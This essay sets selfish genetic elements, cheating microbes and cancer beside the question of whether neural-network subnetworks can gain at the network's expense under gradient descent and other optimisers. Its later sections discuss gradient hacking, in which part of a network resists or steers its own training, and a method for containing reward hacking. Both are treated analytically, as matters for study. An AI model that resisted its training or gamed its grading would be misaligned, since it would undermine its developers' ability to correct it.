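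The equation also gives the condition for meiotic drive if each animal counts as a group of two matching chromosomes. A rare driver makes up half of a carrier's pair and a share *k* of its working gametes. If the driver's frequency in the population is *q* and carriers have fitness *w*, the within-group term is approximately *qw*(2*k* − 1) and the between-group term is −*q*(1 − *w*). Their sum is *q*(2*kw* − 1), so the driver spreads when 2*kw* > 1. The driver with *k* at 0.95 and *w* at 0.6 gains 54% inside carriers and loses 40% through their lower fitness, which gives the 14% growth per generation calculated earlier.

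The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for every population but does not identify causes. Michod uses an old example in which chance puts more fast deer in one herd than in another. The faster herd will probably survive better, which makes the between-group term positive even if the deer don't affect one another and each would run just as fast alone. To separate such cases from real group effects, Michod and his colleague Deborah Shelton ask what fitness an individual would have if it left its group. The cheating example assumes that cheaters lower the output of the cooperators around them, so its group effect is real, but establishing such an effect in nature takes an experiment.

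### Mixing amoebae

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. Thousands of cells then gather and build a fruiting body, in which about 80% become spores and the other 20% die to form a stalk that holds the spores up. A lineage can cheat by contributing less than its share to the stalk. Its opportunity to cheat depends on relatedness, the probability that two cells share a gene through common descent. Howe and colleagues report an average relatedness of 0.98 in natural fruiting bodies, where 1 would mean a perfect clone.

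*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes and extends an experiment, published in 2011, in which Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues lowered relatedness. They started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each of 31 rounds, they mixed a million spores thoroughly and spread them on a fresh plate, so that a new mutant nearly always had non-mutants for neighbours. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer build a fruiting body alone, and in one line 69% could not. In mixtures with the ancestor, total spore production fell as the share of these clones rose.

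To test whether such mutants had spread for some other reason, such as being better at eating bacteria, Walker and colleagues examined lines that had evolved in similarly mixed conditions but were moved to fresh food every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. None of the clones they screened had completely lost the ability to build fruiting bodies, though about 3% built misshapen ones. This control used three wild strains instead of the laboratory clone, so it is not a perfect match, but it strongly suggests that the mutants had gained their advantage during the social stage. Fourteen of the original 24 lines also had mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, which suggests selection rather than chance.

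Low relatedness does not always lead to more cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of the amoeba. A single strain took over every population at high relatedness, while three strains predominated at low relatedness, and the researchers concluded that cheating did not explain the difference. Cheats can also damage the structure they exploit. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* reports that mixed fruiting bodies work less well when they contain cheats that cannot build a stalk alone. This damage limits the cheats even when they have many partners to exploit.

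### Fusing fungi

The 2011 experiment did not include matching lines at high relatedness. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) made that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. The fungus grows as a network of filaments through which cell nuclei can move, so the parts that compete are nuclei. When colonies of the standard strain meet, they fuse and share everything. The researchers compared this strain with a mutant that cannot fuse, so each of its spores grows into a separate colony. They kept eight lines of each strain and transferred 1% of the spores to fresh medium 31 times, over about 205 generations.

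Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, by a factor of three on average, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not. Every fusing line contained cheats that grew slowly and produced few spores when alone. Most of these cheats beat the ancestor when they started as 10% of a mixture, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output. The cheats lost this advantage when paired with a strain they could not fuse with.

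In both treatments, every nucleus passed through a single-celled spore at each transfer. The fusing lines still lost cooperation, because their colonies merged soon after the spores germinated. Starting from one cell therefore protects a group only if the group stays separate from other groups afterwards.

High relatedness may not have excluded cheating completely. When alone, one cheat made about 7 times fewer spores than the ancestor and another about 64 times fewer, yet both did no worse than the ancestor in mixtures where fusion was impossible. Perhaps they fed on enzymes that their neighbours released or on the contents of dead cells. After ten more transfers, types that seemed to produce fewer spores made up 10%, 28% and 53% of three of the eight lines that could not fuse. The evidence that these types produced fewer spores is weak, and the researchers did not test whether they had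 a competitive advantage.

Cheats rarely took over, even in the fusing lines. After 41 transfers, they had replaced the cooperators in one line and made up between 5% and 38% of the other seven. In one of those seven, cheats did better than cooperators only when cheats were rare. A local advantage can thus disappear as a cheat spreads and runs out of cooperators to exploit.

### Selfish mitochondria

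Experiments with yeast mitochondria have varied the strength of selection on the whole, in this case the cell. A cell contains many copies of mitochondrial DNA. Some defective copies multiply faster than normal ones inside the cell, although they reduce or eliminate its ability to use oxygen to release energy. Yeast can survive without this ability, so geneticists could build strains with a mixture of working and defective copies and grow them in populations of different sizes. Chance has more influence in small populations, which weakens selection among cells. The inability to use oxygen evolved only in the small populations. As a control, the geneticists also followed mitochondrial mutations that give resistance to an antibiotic, and these showed no trend at any population size.

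A worm experiment gave a similar result. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) kept the roundworm *Caenorhabditis briggsae* at population sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for up to 50 generations (*Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*). New defective types of mitochondrial DNA rose in frequency and persisted almost exclusively in the small populations. In some populations of 1,000, the amount of defective DNA fell.

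Yeast also allows a test of independent transmission, because its genetic elements are inherited together unless the cells mate. In *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast*, Harrison, MacLean and colleagues followed a parasitic plasmid through 22 rounds of sexual reproduction. Its copy number per cell rose by about 13 in the sexual populations and fell by about 5 in the asexual ones. Mitochondria that could not use oxygen also invaded the sexual populations quickly but did not invade the asexual ones.

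These two conditions can work against each other. *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) reports that cheating mitochondria evolved when experimenters repeatedly cut yeast populations to a small size but forced the yeast to mate with other lineages. Small populations produce fewer new mutations, and few of the spontaneous mutants in a large sample were cheats. Regular access to new lineages was still enough for the rare cheats to spread.

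Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured selection on defective mitochondrial DNA both within and among worms in another roundworm, *C. elegans*. To isolate selection within worms, they followed separate family lines that could not compete with each other. Defective DNA was less common in embryos than in their parents, but it multiplied as the embryos grew and on average ended up more common in the adult offspring than in the parents. To isolate selection among worms, they kept carriers on the same food plates as normal worms for ten generations. The share of carriers declined in all eight replicates. In populations made up only of carriers, the defective DNA stayed at around 60% of the total. These measurements correspond to the two terms of the Price equation, which here have opposite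 signs.

### Starting from one cell and separating the germline

Most familiar animals start life as a fertilised egg and set their germline apart early. Both traits restrict the conditions under which cells can defect. The single-celled stage, called a bottleneck, leaves little genetic variation among an animal's cells beyond the mutations that arise as it grows. If a selfish mutation does get into an egg or sperm, every cell of the offspring inherits it, so there are no normal cells to exploit and the whole animal is harmed.

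Separating the germline removes a route of transmission, since body cells can no longer give rise to eggs or sperm. In *C. elegans*, the cells that will form the germline are distinct after four rounds of division. Howe and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the precursor of these cells from eight-cell embryos. The worms developed normally but had no eggs or sperm, because no other cells could produce them.

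Early separation also leaves less time for mutations. In Michod's model, groups of cells grow from a single cell through 40 rounds of division. Each division has a 0.3% chance of turning a cooperating cell into a defector, and defectors divide 10% faster. Mutation alone would turn about 11% of the cells into defectors after 40 rounds. Michod then adds a gene that sets aside a germline. Germline cells divide for only 5 rounds, so mutation alone would turn about 1.5% of them into defectors. The gene spreads because its carriers pass on cooperation more reliably. As it spreads, the frequency of cooperation in the population rises from nearly zero to more than 90%.

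The model shows that reducing conflict could have favoured an early germline, but not that it did. Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that early separation of the germline is a direct result of conflict among cells. Division of labour may instead have come first. In the green algae related to *Volvox*, cells can't swim and reproduce at the same time for long, so a colony benefits when some cells specialise in swimming and others in reproduction. Howe and colleagues think that reproductive specialisation probably arose for reasons like this, and that conflict may then have favoured separating the germline earlier in development.

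Neither safeguard is very effective against transposons and meiotic drivers. A fertilised egg is one cell, but it may contain a driver on one chromosome and a competing allele on the matching one, and mating creates new pairs like this every generation. Drivers and successful transposons are also already in the germline, so separating the germline from the rest of the body doesn't affect their transmission. Organisms limit them by other means, such as recombination and suppressor genes.

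Cells can compete inside the germline too. The stem cells that produce sperm divide throughout a man's adult life. Some mutations make these cells multiply faster than their neighbours and also cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them. The risk of these disorders rises with the father's age more steeply than the mutation rate alone would explain. Each affected child has the mutation in every cell, so the bottleneck ends the competition among cells but leaves the whole child with the disorder.

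### Animals that thrive without these safeguards

Howe and colleagues point out that many animals survive without these two safeguards, which suggests that animals don't need both to keep their cells cooperating. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, usually reproduces by growing a many-celled bud. Some starfish and many flatworms split and regrow the missing parts. Sponges, *Hydra* and planarian flatworms also have cells that can produce both body cells and eggs or sperm throughout life. A strict, early germline is known only in a minority of the major animal groups, including vertebrates, molluscs and the group that contains insects and roundworms.

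Asexual strains of the planarian *Schmidtea mediterranea* are an extreme case, because they reproduce only by splitting and so lack both safeguards. Laboratories have maintained them for decades, and they seem to function as well as sexual strains. Worms from asexual populations carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than worms from sexual ones, which is some sign of the expected risk. Selection could act on this variation, but nobody has shown that selfish cell lineages are spreading in these worms.

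Howe and colleagues found only one animal in which cells of one lineage exploit another's body in this way. When colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* fuse, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and survive only in its blood-borne stem cells and reproductive organs. Because fusion brings together cells that differ at many genes, this case is much closer to the mixed amoebae and fungi than to a planarian that splits in two.

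Several things could explain the lack of conflict elsewhere. Most mutations harm the cell that has them, so selection among cells removes them. An occasional sexual generation may restore uniformity often enough, and some supposedly asexual species may have sex that biologists have not seen. Selection among animals can also eliminate those with too many selfish cells. Finally, bodies may police their cells, much as honeybee workers remove eggs that other workers lay. Restricting stem cells to particular places in the body may be a form of policing, as may many animals' tumour defences.

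These animals are good evidence that cooperation can last without a separate germline or a bottleneck in every generation. They are weaker evidence that nothing selfish happens inside them, because few researchers have looked. Settling the question would require following cell lineages in animals such as *Hydra* over many rounds of budding and measuring selection among both the cells and the animals.

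### Which conditions are necessary?

Under the Price equation, a part can spread by selection inside a whole only if the first three conditions hold. If the parts do not differ, or if every part is copied and transmitted in step with the rest, the within-group term is zero. If parts differ in their rate of copying but do not pass the difference on, any gain disappears in the next round. Heritable differences that affect the rate of copying or transmission give some parts a local fitness advantage. In line with this reasoning, experiments found that cheating fungi lost their advantage when they couldn't fuse with cooperators, and that selfish mitochondria failed to invade yeast that reproduced without sex.

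Defection, by definition, harms the whole. A part that spreads without causing harm, as *NOTCH1* mutants do in a healthy oesophagus, has only become more common. The harm does not produce the part's local advantage, and it usually works against the defector by reducing the output of the group it depends on.

A defecting part needs selection on the whole organism to be weak only if it is to persist across generations. A tumour grows within one lifetime, so it can kill its host however strongly selection favours animals without tumours. A transposon or driver can spread through a population only if its gain within carriers outweighs their loss of fitness. Small populations and harm that appears late in life both help it spread, because they weaken selection against carriers.

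The remaining features make defection easier but are not required for it. A defector can spread by making extra copies of itself, but meiotic drivers spread without doing so. Inheritance over many generations lets a defector acquire complex adaptations, such as the linked genes of the *t* haplotype, but most cancers do their damage without it. Selfish cells have more opportunity in organisms that lack a bottleneck or a separate germline, but planarians show that this need not lead to visible conflict.

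Heredity is the requirement most open to dispute. Prieto describes a recent view that natural selection does not need parents and offspring. On this view, a pattern of interaction among organisms can count as the thing selected if different organisms recreate it in each generation, as different singers can perform the same song. The three cases can't settle whether selection needs descent, because transposons, drivers and tumour cells all form ordinary lines of descent. They do show that descent allows small gains to accumulate, because a difference that raises a part's success in one round is still there in the next.

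## Does gradient descent let a subnetwork gain by harming the network?

The evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore has compared selfish parts of organisms with possible selfish parts of neural networks, in notes she wrote in 2022 and published in April 2025. She describes two ways part of a network might resist training. In one, the part has a goal of its own, works out that training could change that goal, and alters the network's performance to steer how training changes it. She thinks cancer is the closest match, because cancer cells also resist the controls that would stop them. In the other, a circuit has no goal and persists only because training fails to rewrite it. She compares this to meiotic drive, and expects it mainly where something shields the circuit from updates or where disturbing it would raise the loss.

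Elmore calls the comparison speculative, and the parallels with cancer and driving genes are both loose. A cancer spreads because its cells multiply, but a part of a network need not multiply to steer its own training. A driving gene reaches more than its share of offspring, while a circuit that merely stays the same has gained nothing. If disturbing the circuit would raise the loss, the network depends on it, so the circuit may persist for the same reason a useful gene does.

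Elmore regards recombination as the main way genomes keep their genes working together, and she finds no direct analogue in gradient descent. Recombination moves a gene among different neighbours, which lets selection act on it separately from them. Gradient descent may have less need for such a mechanism because it already calculates a separate slope for every weight. But each slope is correct only for the current values of all the other weights, so a part can become hard to remove once the rest of the network has adjusted to it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, comes closest to recombination because it keeps changing which parts work together.

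### What one small step does to the loss

Let *g* be the slope of the loss for one weight and η the step size, so that each step changes the weight by −η*g*. For a small step, the effect on the loss is roughly the change in the weight times the slope, or −η*g*². Adding up the effects of all the weights gives

change in loss ≈ −η × (sum of *g*² over all weights).

A square can't be negative, so when the step is small enough to ignore curvature, the update to each weight either lowers the shared loss or leaves it unchanged. The same is true of any subnetwork, wherever one draws its boundary.

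Suppose a component of the network adds *c* times a random signal that is unrelated to the target and has an average square of 1. If the loss is half the average squared error, the component adds *c*²/2 to it. The slope with respect to *c* is then *c*, so each step of gradient descent multiplies *c* by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1, *c* falls from 1 to about 0.005 in 50 steps. If the component added *c*² to the loss instead, *c* would fall to about 0.00001 in the same number of steps.

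A meiotic driver can do the opposite. The driver in the earlier example, which costs its carriers 40% of their fitness but grows by 14% a generation while it is rare, would grow about 700-fold in 50 generations. Loss and fitness have different units, so the two costs are only loosely comparable. What matters is that the driver has a second source of growth that can outweigh its cost. For the useless component to spread, the update would need an extra term, such as

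new *c* = *c* − η*c* + *rc*,

where *r* is a rate of growth that doesn't depend on the loss. The component would then grow whenever *r* exceeded η. In plain gradient descent, *r* is zero.

### Which conditions does a subnetwork meet?

Heritable variation is the condition shared by transposons, drivers and cancers that a subnetwork most easily meets. Weights differ from one another, and each gradient descent step starts from the values the previous step left, so the differences persist.

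Whether subnetworks replicate independently is more doubtful. Training adjusts a single copy of the network, normally with a fixed number of weights, so it neither creates nor removes parts. A subnetwork can still gain influence by strengthening its connections, and some do this faster than others. If unequal growth counts as unequal transmission, subnetworks meet the replication condition in a weak sense.

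The comparison with selfish genetic elements and cancer fails on local advantage. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate of η, the learning rate, times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so a part can grow faster than its neighbours only if its growth lowers the loss. The loss also affects every weight at every step, so selection on the whole is not weak or late in the usual sense.

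With only one network, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero, because there are no other groups to differ from. Normally, nothing would then oppose selfish parts. But gradient descent changes the parts according to the whole network's performance, so the missing term doesn't let them gain at the network's expense.

Some neural networks learn by mutation and selection, so the missing population might be an accident of how programmers write the algorithm. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analysed a simple version of this kind of learning. At each step, the computer adds a small random number to every weight and recalculates the loss. It keeps the mutated network if the loss has fallen, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the rise in loss gets larger. In the limit of very small mutations,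 this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. In a simulation with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the path of gradient descent, and a network with 7,489 weights gave a similar result.

Even with this equivalence, there is no population of parts, because the computer accepts or rejects all the mutations together, according to the loss of the whole network. Whitelam and colleagues stress that the equivalence needs only one copy of the network. Even a population of copies would contain competing networks, each with its full set of parts, much like the asexual yeast that selfish plasmids and mitochondria failed to invade.

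Mutation does allow some hitchhiking, because a harmful change in one subnetwork can survive a step if a helpful change elsewhere outweighs it. These harmful changes are as likely to affect one part as another, and later steps tend to reverse them. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude more complicated schemes, including those in which networks exchange information, so their result does not show whether parts could spread from one network to another.

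### Could a part defend itself?

If the loss is smooth and a tiny increase in a weight raises it, a tiny decrease must lower it, unless the slope is zero. So except where the slope is zero, a part can't be protected from gradient descent by every change to it making the network perform badly. A cliff in the loss a short distance away offers no protection either, because the slope describes only the immediate surroundings. Training may go over the cliff, and the next slopes will then reflect the damage.

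Researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for the hypothetical case in which part of a network steers its own training. A group at the research organisation EleutherAI tried to construct an example by hand and, according to its *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, found neither a good example nor a proof that none can exist. This is some evidence that gradient hacking is difficult under ordinary training, but a long training run might still produce it.

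Flat directions, in which the loss hardly changes as a weight moves, protect a useless component more modestly. Suppose the component's strength, *c*, is the product of two equal weights, as it would be if the signal passed through two layers. The slope of the loss for each weight is then *c* times the other weight, so it shrinks quickly as both weights shrink. Starting from 1 with the same step size, *c* is still about 0.09 after 50 steps, instead of 0.005. The component lasts longer, but by then it adds only about 0.004 to the loss.

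A part that does a lot of harm is harder to hide. Its internal weights may have slopes close to zero, but its output has to reach the rest of the network through some connection. If weakening that connection slightly would lower the loss, gradient descent will weaken it. A seriously harmful part can therefore stay in place only where small changes don't help, for example because the rest of the network has adapted to it and only a large reorganisation would do better. This is a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but worse than some distant alternative. The part persists there at the network's expense without having grown at its expense. (A pattern that kept slopes small elsewhere in the network would be a different kind of threat.)

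### Steps of a realistic size

Real steps have a finite size, so parts that each take a helpful step can do damage together. If the outputs of 25 identical components add up to a total that is 1 too low, then with η at 0.1, each component raises its output by 0.1. Any one of these changes alone would reduce the error to 0.9, but together they add 2.5, which leaves the total 1.5 too high and more than doubles the squared error. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) describes why this happens in real networks: all the layers change to reduce one shared error, so a change in one can affect any other.

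The overshoot depends on curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Along a direction with curvature *S*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*S*, so the distance grows if *S* is more than 2/η. The useless component has a curvature of 1, so with η at 2.1 it would change sign at every step and grow about 117-fold in 50 steps. Gradient descent can therefore make a harmful component grow, but it would do the same to any other component with the same curvature, including a useful one that had moved past its best value.

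Networks often train close to this threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, followed an image classifier trained with a step size of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The largest curvature reached that threshold after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, and the loss rose. The swings moved the network into a less curved region and then died down. This cycle repeated, but the loss still fell over the long run.

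The swings lower the curvature because of a term that the simple calculation leaves out. If the weights are a distance *x* from the centre of a swing, the slopes there include an extra ½*x*² times the slope of the curvature. The back-and-forth part averages out, but *x*² is positive on both sides, so the push towards lower curvature remains. Cohen and colleagues used this term to informally derive a smooth path that follows the average position of the weights, and checked it against real networks. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the same path as the formal limit of gradient descent in one regime.

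Training with large steps therefore responds to curvature as well as loss. In principle, it could favor a part that lowers the loss only a little over a more useful part that adds too much curvature, leaving the network with a higher loss than it might have had. But the loss along the averaged path still falls, so the network improves more slowly, and no part gains from actively making it worse.

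### Noise from small batches

To save time, programmers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. A step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the full training data. The errors in these estimates cancel on average, but a typical run may not resemble the average.

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives simple cases in which stochastic gradient descent settles where the average loss is highest. In one of them, the loss on a batch is *xw*²/2, where *w* is the only weight and *x* takes one of two values with equal probability, say 1 and −1.2. The average loss is then −0.05*w*², so *w* = 0 is the worst possible value, and gradient descent on the average loss would move away from it. With a step size of 1, however, a batch with *x*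 = 1 sets *w* to zero, where the gradient is zero for every batch, so it stays there. A batch with *x* = −1.2 multiplies *w* by 2.2. After ten steps, the chance that *w* has avoided zero is below 0.1%. With a step size below about 0.17, *w* moves away from zero and the average loss falls.

The same thing can happen more gradually. If noise multiplies a weight by 1.5 as often as by 0.5, its expected value stays the same. But one step of each kind leaves 75% of the original weight, so a typical weight shrinks towards zero.

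*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in larger networks. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, they usually stay at zero because the slope of the loss for each weight is also zero. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights also stay identical because they receive the same updates. Noise can pull a network towards either arrangement, even when this raises the loss on the full training data. In two image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical neurons, and training with larger steps usually left fewer independent neurons.

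This is an exception to the rule that training follows the loss, but a poor model of defection, because the noise mostly removes parts or makes them redundant. Some neurons become identical, but not because a successful one copied itself. The remaining neurons gain influence as others disappear, but they don't cause the disappearance.

### When the optimiser rescales the slopes

Many training programs modify the basic rule. Momentum replaces the current slope with a running average of recent ones, which can carry a weight past its best value. Adam, one of the most widely used methods, combines momentum with a separate effective step size for each weight, dividing each update by a running estimate of how large that weight's slopes have been. The first-order argument still holds if the slopes come from the full training data and there is no momentum, because dividing by a positive number doesn't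 reverse any weight's step.

With batches, the rescaling can let a part grow without lowering the average loss. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) proved this with an example of a single weight *x*, restricted to values between −1 and 1. In the version in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), one batch out of *n* has the loss *nx* and the others each have the loss −*x*. With ten batches, the losses add up to 10*x* − 9*x*, or *x*, so the best value of *x* is −1.

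Plain gradient descent moves *x* down by 10η on the unusual batch and up by a total of 9η on the other nine, so the net move is in the right direction. Now suppose we use Adam with no momentum and a very short memory for the size of past slopes. It divides the large slope by about 10 and most of the small ones by about 1. This moves *x* down by about η on the unusual batch and up by a total of nearly 9η on the others, so *x* rises until it reaches 1, the worst value allowed.

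This is the exception under a single loss that most resembles meiotic drive. Suppose *x* is the strength of a component that helps slightly on most batches and does great harm on a few. Adam's rescaling makes the component's growth depend on how often it helps, largely regardless of how much it harms. The component can therefore grow even if it harms the network overall, as a meiotic driver can spread even if it harms the organism.

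The example depends on unusual settings, though. With a common setting, Adam tracks the size of slopes over about 1,000 steps, so it would divide all ten slopes by nearly the same number, about 3.3, and *x* would move in the right direction. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) points out that the original proof fixes Adam's settings first and then chooses a number of batches large enough to make Adam fail with those settings. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) adds that choosing settings to suit the number of batches prevents the failure, but presenting the batches in random order doesn't. The risk is therefore greatest for components whose harm is concentrated in very rare batches, and the example gives no reason to think that a network would tend to produce such components.

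Adam can also overshoot, as plain gradient descent does. Fong and Yang (2026) found in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that when Adam trains on the full data near its stability threshold, successive gradients repeatedly point in almost opposite directions. Averaging the weights over time removed much of this oscillation and often lowered the loss. Averaging would not so easily remove a lasting gain that a part had made at the network's expense.

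### Parts that follow different losses

In all these exceptions, every weight is trained on the same loss, but a designer can train different parts on different losses. Suppose the useless component is trained only on its own loss, (*c* − 1)²/2, which is lowest when its strength *c* is 1. Starting from zero with η at 0.1, *c* reaches 0.995 after 50 steps. The network's loss rises by almost 0.5, and no later step reduces it. If the network's loss measures the performance of the whole, this component meets the definition of defection.

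More generally, let part A follow loss *L*ₐ while part B follows loss *L*ᵦ. To first order, one step changes *L*ₐ by

−η × (sum of squared slopes of *L*ₐ over A's weights) − η × (sum of slope of *L*ₐ × slope of *L*ᵦ over B's weights).

The first term can't be positive. The second is positive whenever the changes in B that lower its own loss raise *L*ₐ overall. The second term therefore supplies the growth term that plain gradient descent lacks, because B can now gain by lowering its own loss even when the loss of the whole network doesn't fall.

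Several familiar designs have this structure. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, so each improves largely at the other's expense. Some layer-local training rules give each layer a loss based on its own activity and no gradient from the final output, so training doesn't correct a layer that lowers its own loss while making the final output worse.

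An auxiliary objective, an extra task added during training, is usually a milder case. The designer normally adds its loss to the main loss, and gradient descent updates every weight to reduce the sum. The first-order argument then applies to the sum but not to the main loss alone. If the component's private loss is added at half weight, the component's strength settles at 1/3 and it raises the main loss by only about 0.06.

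Separate losses can also help the designers. In an adversarial network, the second network's success forces the first to produce better images. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses separate updates to contain reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The model has two groups of weights. When a monitor detects a hack, training updates only the second group, so that group learns the behaviour. An undetected hack may then strengthen the hacking features already in the second group instead of creating new ones in the first. The method sometimes fails, but it shows that designers can determine which part acquires a behaviour by giving the parts different updates.

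Conflict between parts trained on separate losses is easier to find than meiotic drive, because the designer has written those losses into the training program. Geneticists may discover meiotic drive only when they cross two populations. A part with its own loss also doesn't grow indefinitely like a transposon or a tumour, because it stops changing once it has minimised that loss, and it makes no copies of itself.

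### Harm to the loss and harm to the designers' aims

The loss only approximates what designers want, so part of a network can lower the loss while making the network worse at the intended task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examines a small network that classifies coloured handwritten digits. The colour often indicates the digit, so a network can use it as a shortcut instead of recognising the shape.

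After training the network, the researchers froze everything except its last layer. They retrained that layer once to identify digits and once to identify colours, with a penalty that discouraged the use of many neurons. Only 4 of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer mattered. Three carried information about shape and one about colour.

The colour neuron is a distinct part that would make the network fail if the colours later changed. Relying on colour lowers the training loss, so gradient descent creates no pressure to remove the neuron. Judged by training loss, the neuron has not defected from the network. It is more like a trait that helps an animal in its usual habitat and harms it elsewhere than like a driver, which harms its carriers while it spreads.

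Conversely, noise that can work against the training loss can help with what the designers want. When Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers with large steps for longer, the networks lost more of their independent neurons and, after a later cut in step size, were more accurate on new images.

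## Can some parts of a network grow by crowding out others?

Under gradient descent on a single loss, a part of a network normally can't grow by raising that loss, but it can still limit the growth of another part. If two subnetworks could both correct the same error, the one that corrects it first leaves the other with less error to learn from. Schaub (2019) made a related point in *What are Neural Networks made of?*, comparing gradient steps to selection because they strengthen features that already help predict the right answer.

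### Two pathways and one error

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parallel pathways, each of which multiplies its input by *D* weights in turn. If all the weights in a pathway equal *a*, its strength is *u* = *a*^*D*. Let the target be 1, so the error, *e*, is 1 minus the sum of the two strengths, and let the loss be *e*²/2.

A small change in one weight changes the pathway's strength by *a*^(*D* − 1) times as much. Gradient descent with small steps therefore changes each weight at the rate *a*^(*D* − 1) × *e*. All *D* weights change together, so the strength grows at the rate *D* × *a*^(2*D* − 2) × *e*. Replacing *a* with *u*^(1/*D*) gives

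growth rate of *u* = *D* × *u*^(2 − 2/*D*) × *e*.

Both pathways have the same *e*, so any difference in growth comes from the power of *u*. With *D* = 2, the power is 1 and both strengths grow by the same percentage, so a pathway that is twice as strong as the other stays twice as strong. With *D* = 3, the power is 4/3. A pathway with twice the strength then has a percentage growth rate about 26% higher, and its lead widens.

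The final strengths follow from dividing one pathway's growth rate by the other's, which removes *e*. For *D* = 3, the result is that *u*₁^(−1/3) − *u*₂^(−1/3) never changes. Starting strengths of 0.02 and 0.01 make this difference 3.684 − 4.642, or −0.958. The only strengths that add up to 1 and give the same difference are about 0.876 and 0.124. The same method works for other depths:

| Weights per pathway (*D*) | Final strengths | Final lead |
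|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 1.02-fold |
| 2 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 0.876 and 0.124 | 7-fold |
| 4 | 0.936 and 0.064 | 15-fold |

Growth stops when the strengths add up to 1, because *e* is then zero. Neither pathway shrinks. With *D* = 3, the weaker one grows from 0.01 to 0.124, although it would have reached 1 by itself. The stronger pathway has a local growth advantage, but the network's loss still falls to zero at every depth in the table. Mutant *Notch1* clones in the mouse oesophagus are a rough parallel, since they spread at their neighbours' expense and leave the tissue working almost normally. Unlike the stronger pathway, though, they also displace existing cells.

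### The neural race

The growth law comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies deep linear networks. These networks have several layers but only multiply and add, so they can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Even so, their training has long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. The paper also shows that a network with one hidden layer learns strong relationships between input and output sooner than weak ones, and that the time it takes to learn a relationship is roughly inversely proportional to the relationship's strength.

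In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) extended the analysis to parallel pathways. They found that as the pathways get deeper, each feature of the data typically ends up mostly in one of them, and small random differences in the starting weights determine which one. In an infinitely wide network these differences vanish, and the pathways share every feature equally. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results.

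A brief handicap early in training can have the same effect as a weak start. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained two pathways of four layers each but blocked all updates to one for the first 150 passes through the data. The other pathway learned every feature. A block from pass 750 to pass 900 made almost no difference, and the two pathways shared the features equally.

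In another experiment, the researchers blocked one pathway early and permanently prevented the other from learning one feature. Once unblocked, the first pathway learned only that feature. It could still learn, and had failed to grow in the earlier experiment only because the other pathway had already removed the error.

The name "neural race" comes from Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*. They studied deep linear networks with switches that activate different pathways for different inputs. One network had ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, which makes 100 possible routes. It could use a separate pathway for each route or a shared pathway for many. A shared pathway receives updates from more training examples, so it learns faster and comes to dominate.

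This outcome helps the network, because a pathway trained on many routes can also handle new ones. In tests with altered versions of two standard image collections, the networks had to learn 1,600 combinations of input and output for one collection and 10,000 for the other. Once training included about 40% of the combinations, the networks did almost as well on the rest. This happened only when the starting weights were small. With large starting weights, the networks learned the trained combinations without developing shared pathways.

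Later work has added other sources of advantage. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, considered a network with two hidden neurons, each forming its own pathway. The learning speed of a pathway depends on

√(4*s*² + λ²),

where *s* is the strength of the relationship in the data and λ is the square of the neuron's output weight minus the sum of the squares of its input weights. Training doesn't change λ. With *s* at 1, raising λ from 0 to 3 makes the pathway about 80% faster. A large enough difference in λ can let one neuron finish learning before the other has properly begun. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the race framework to ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type in which a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative.

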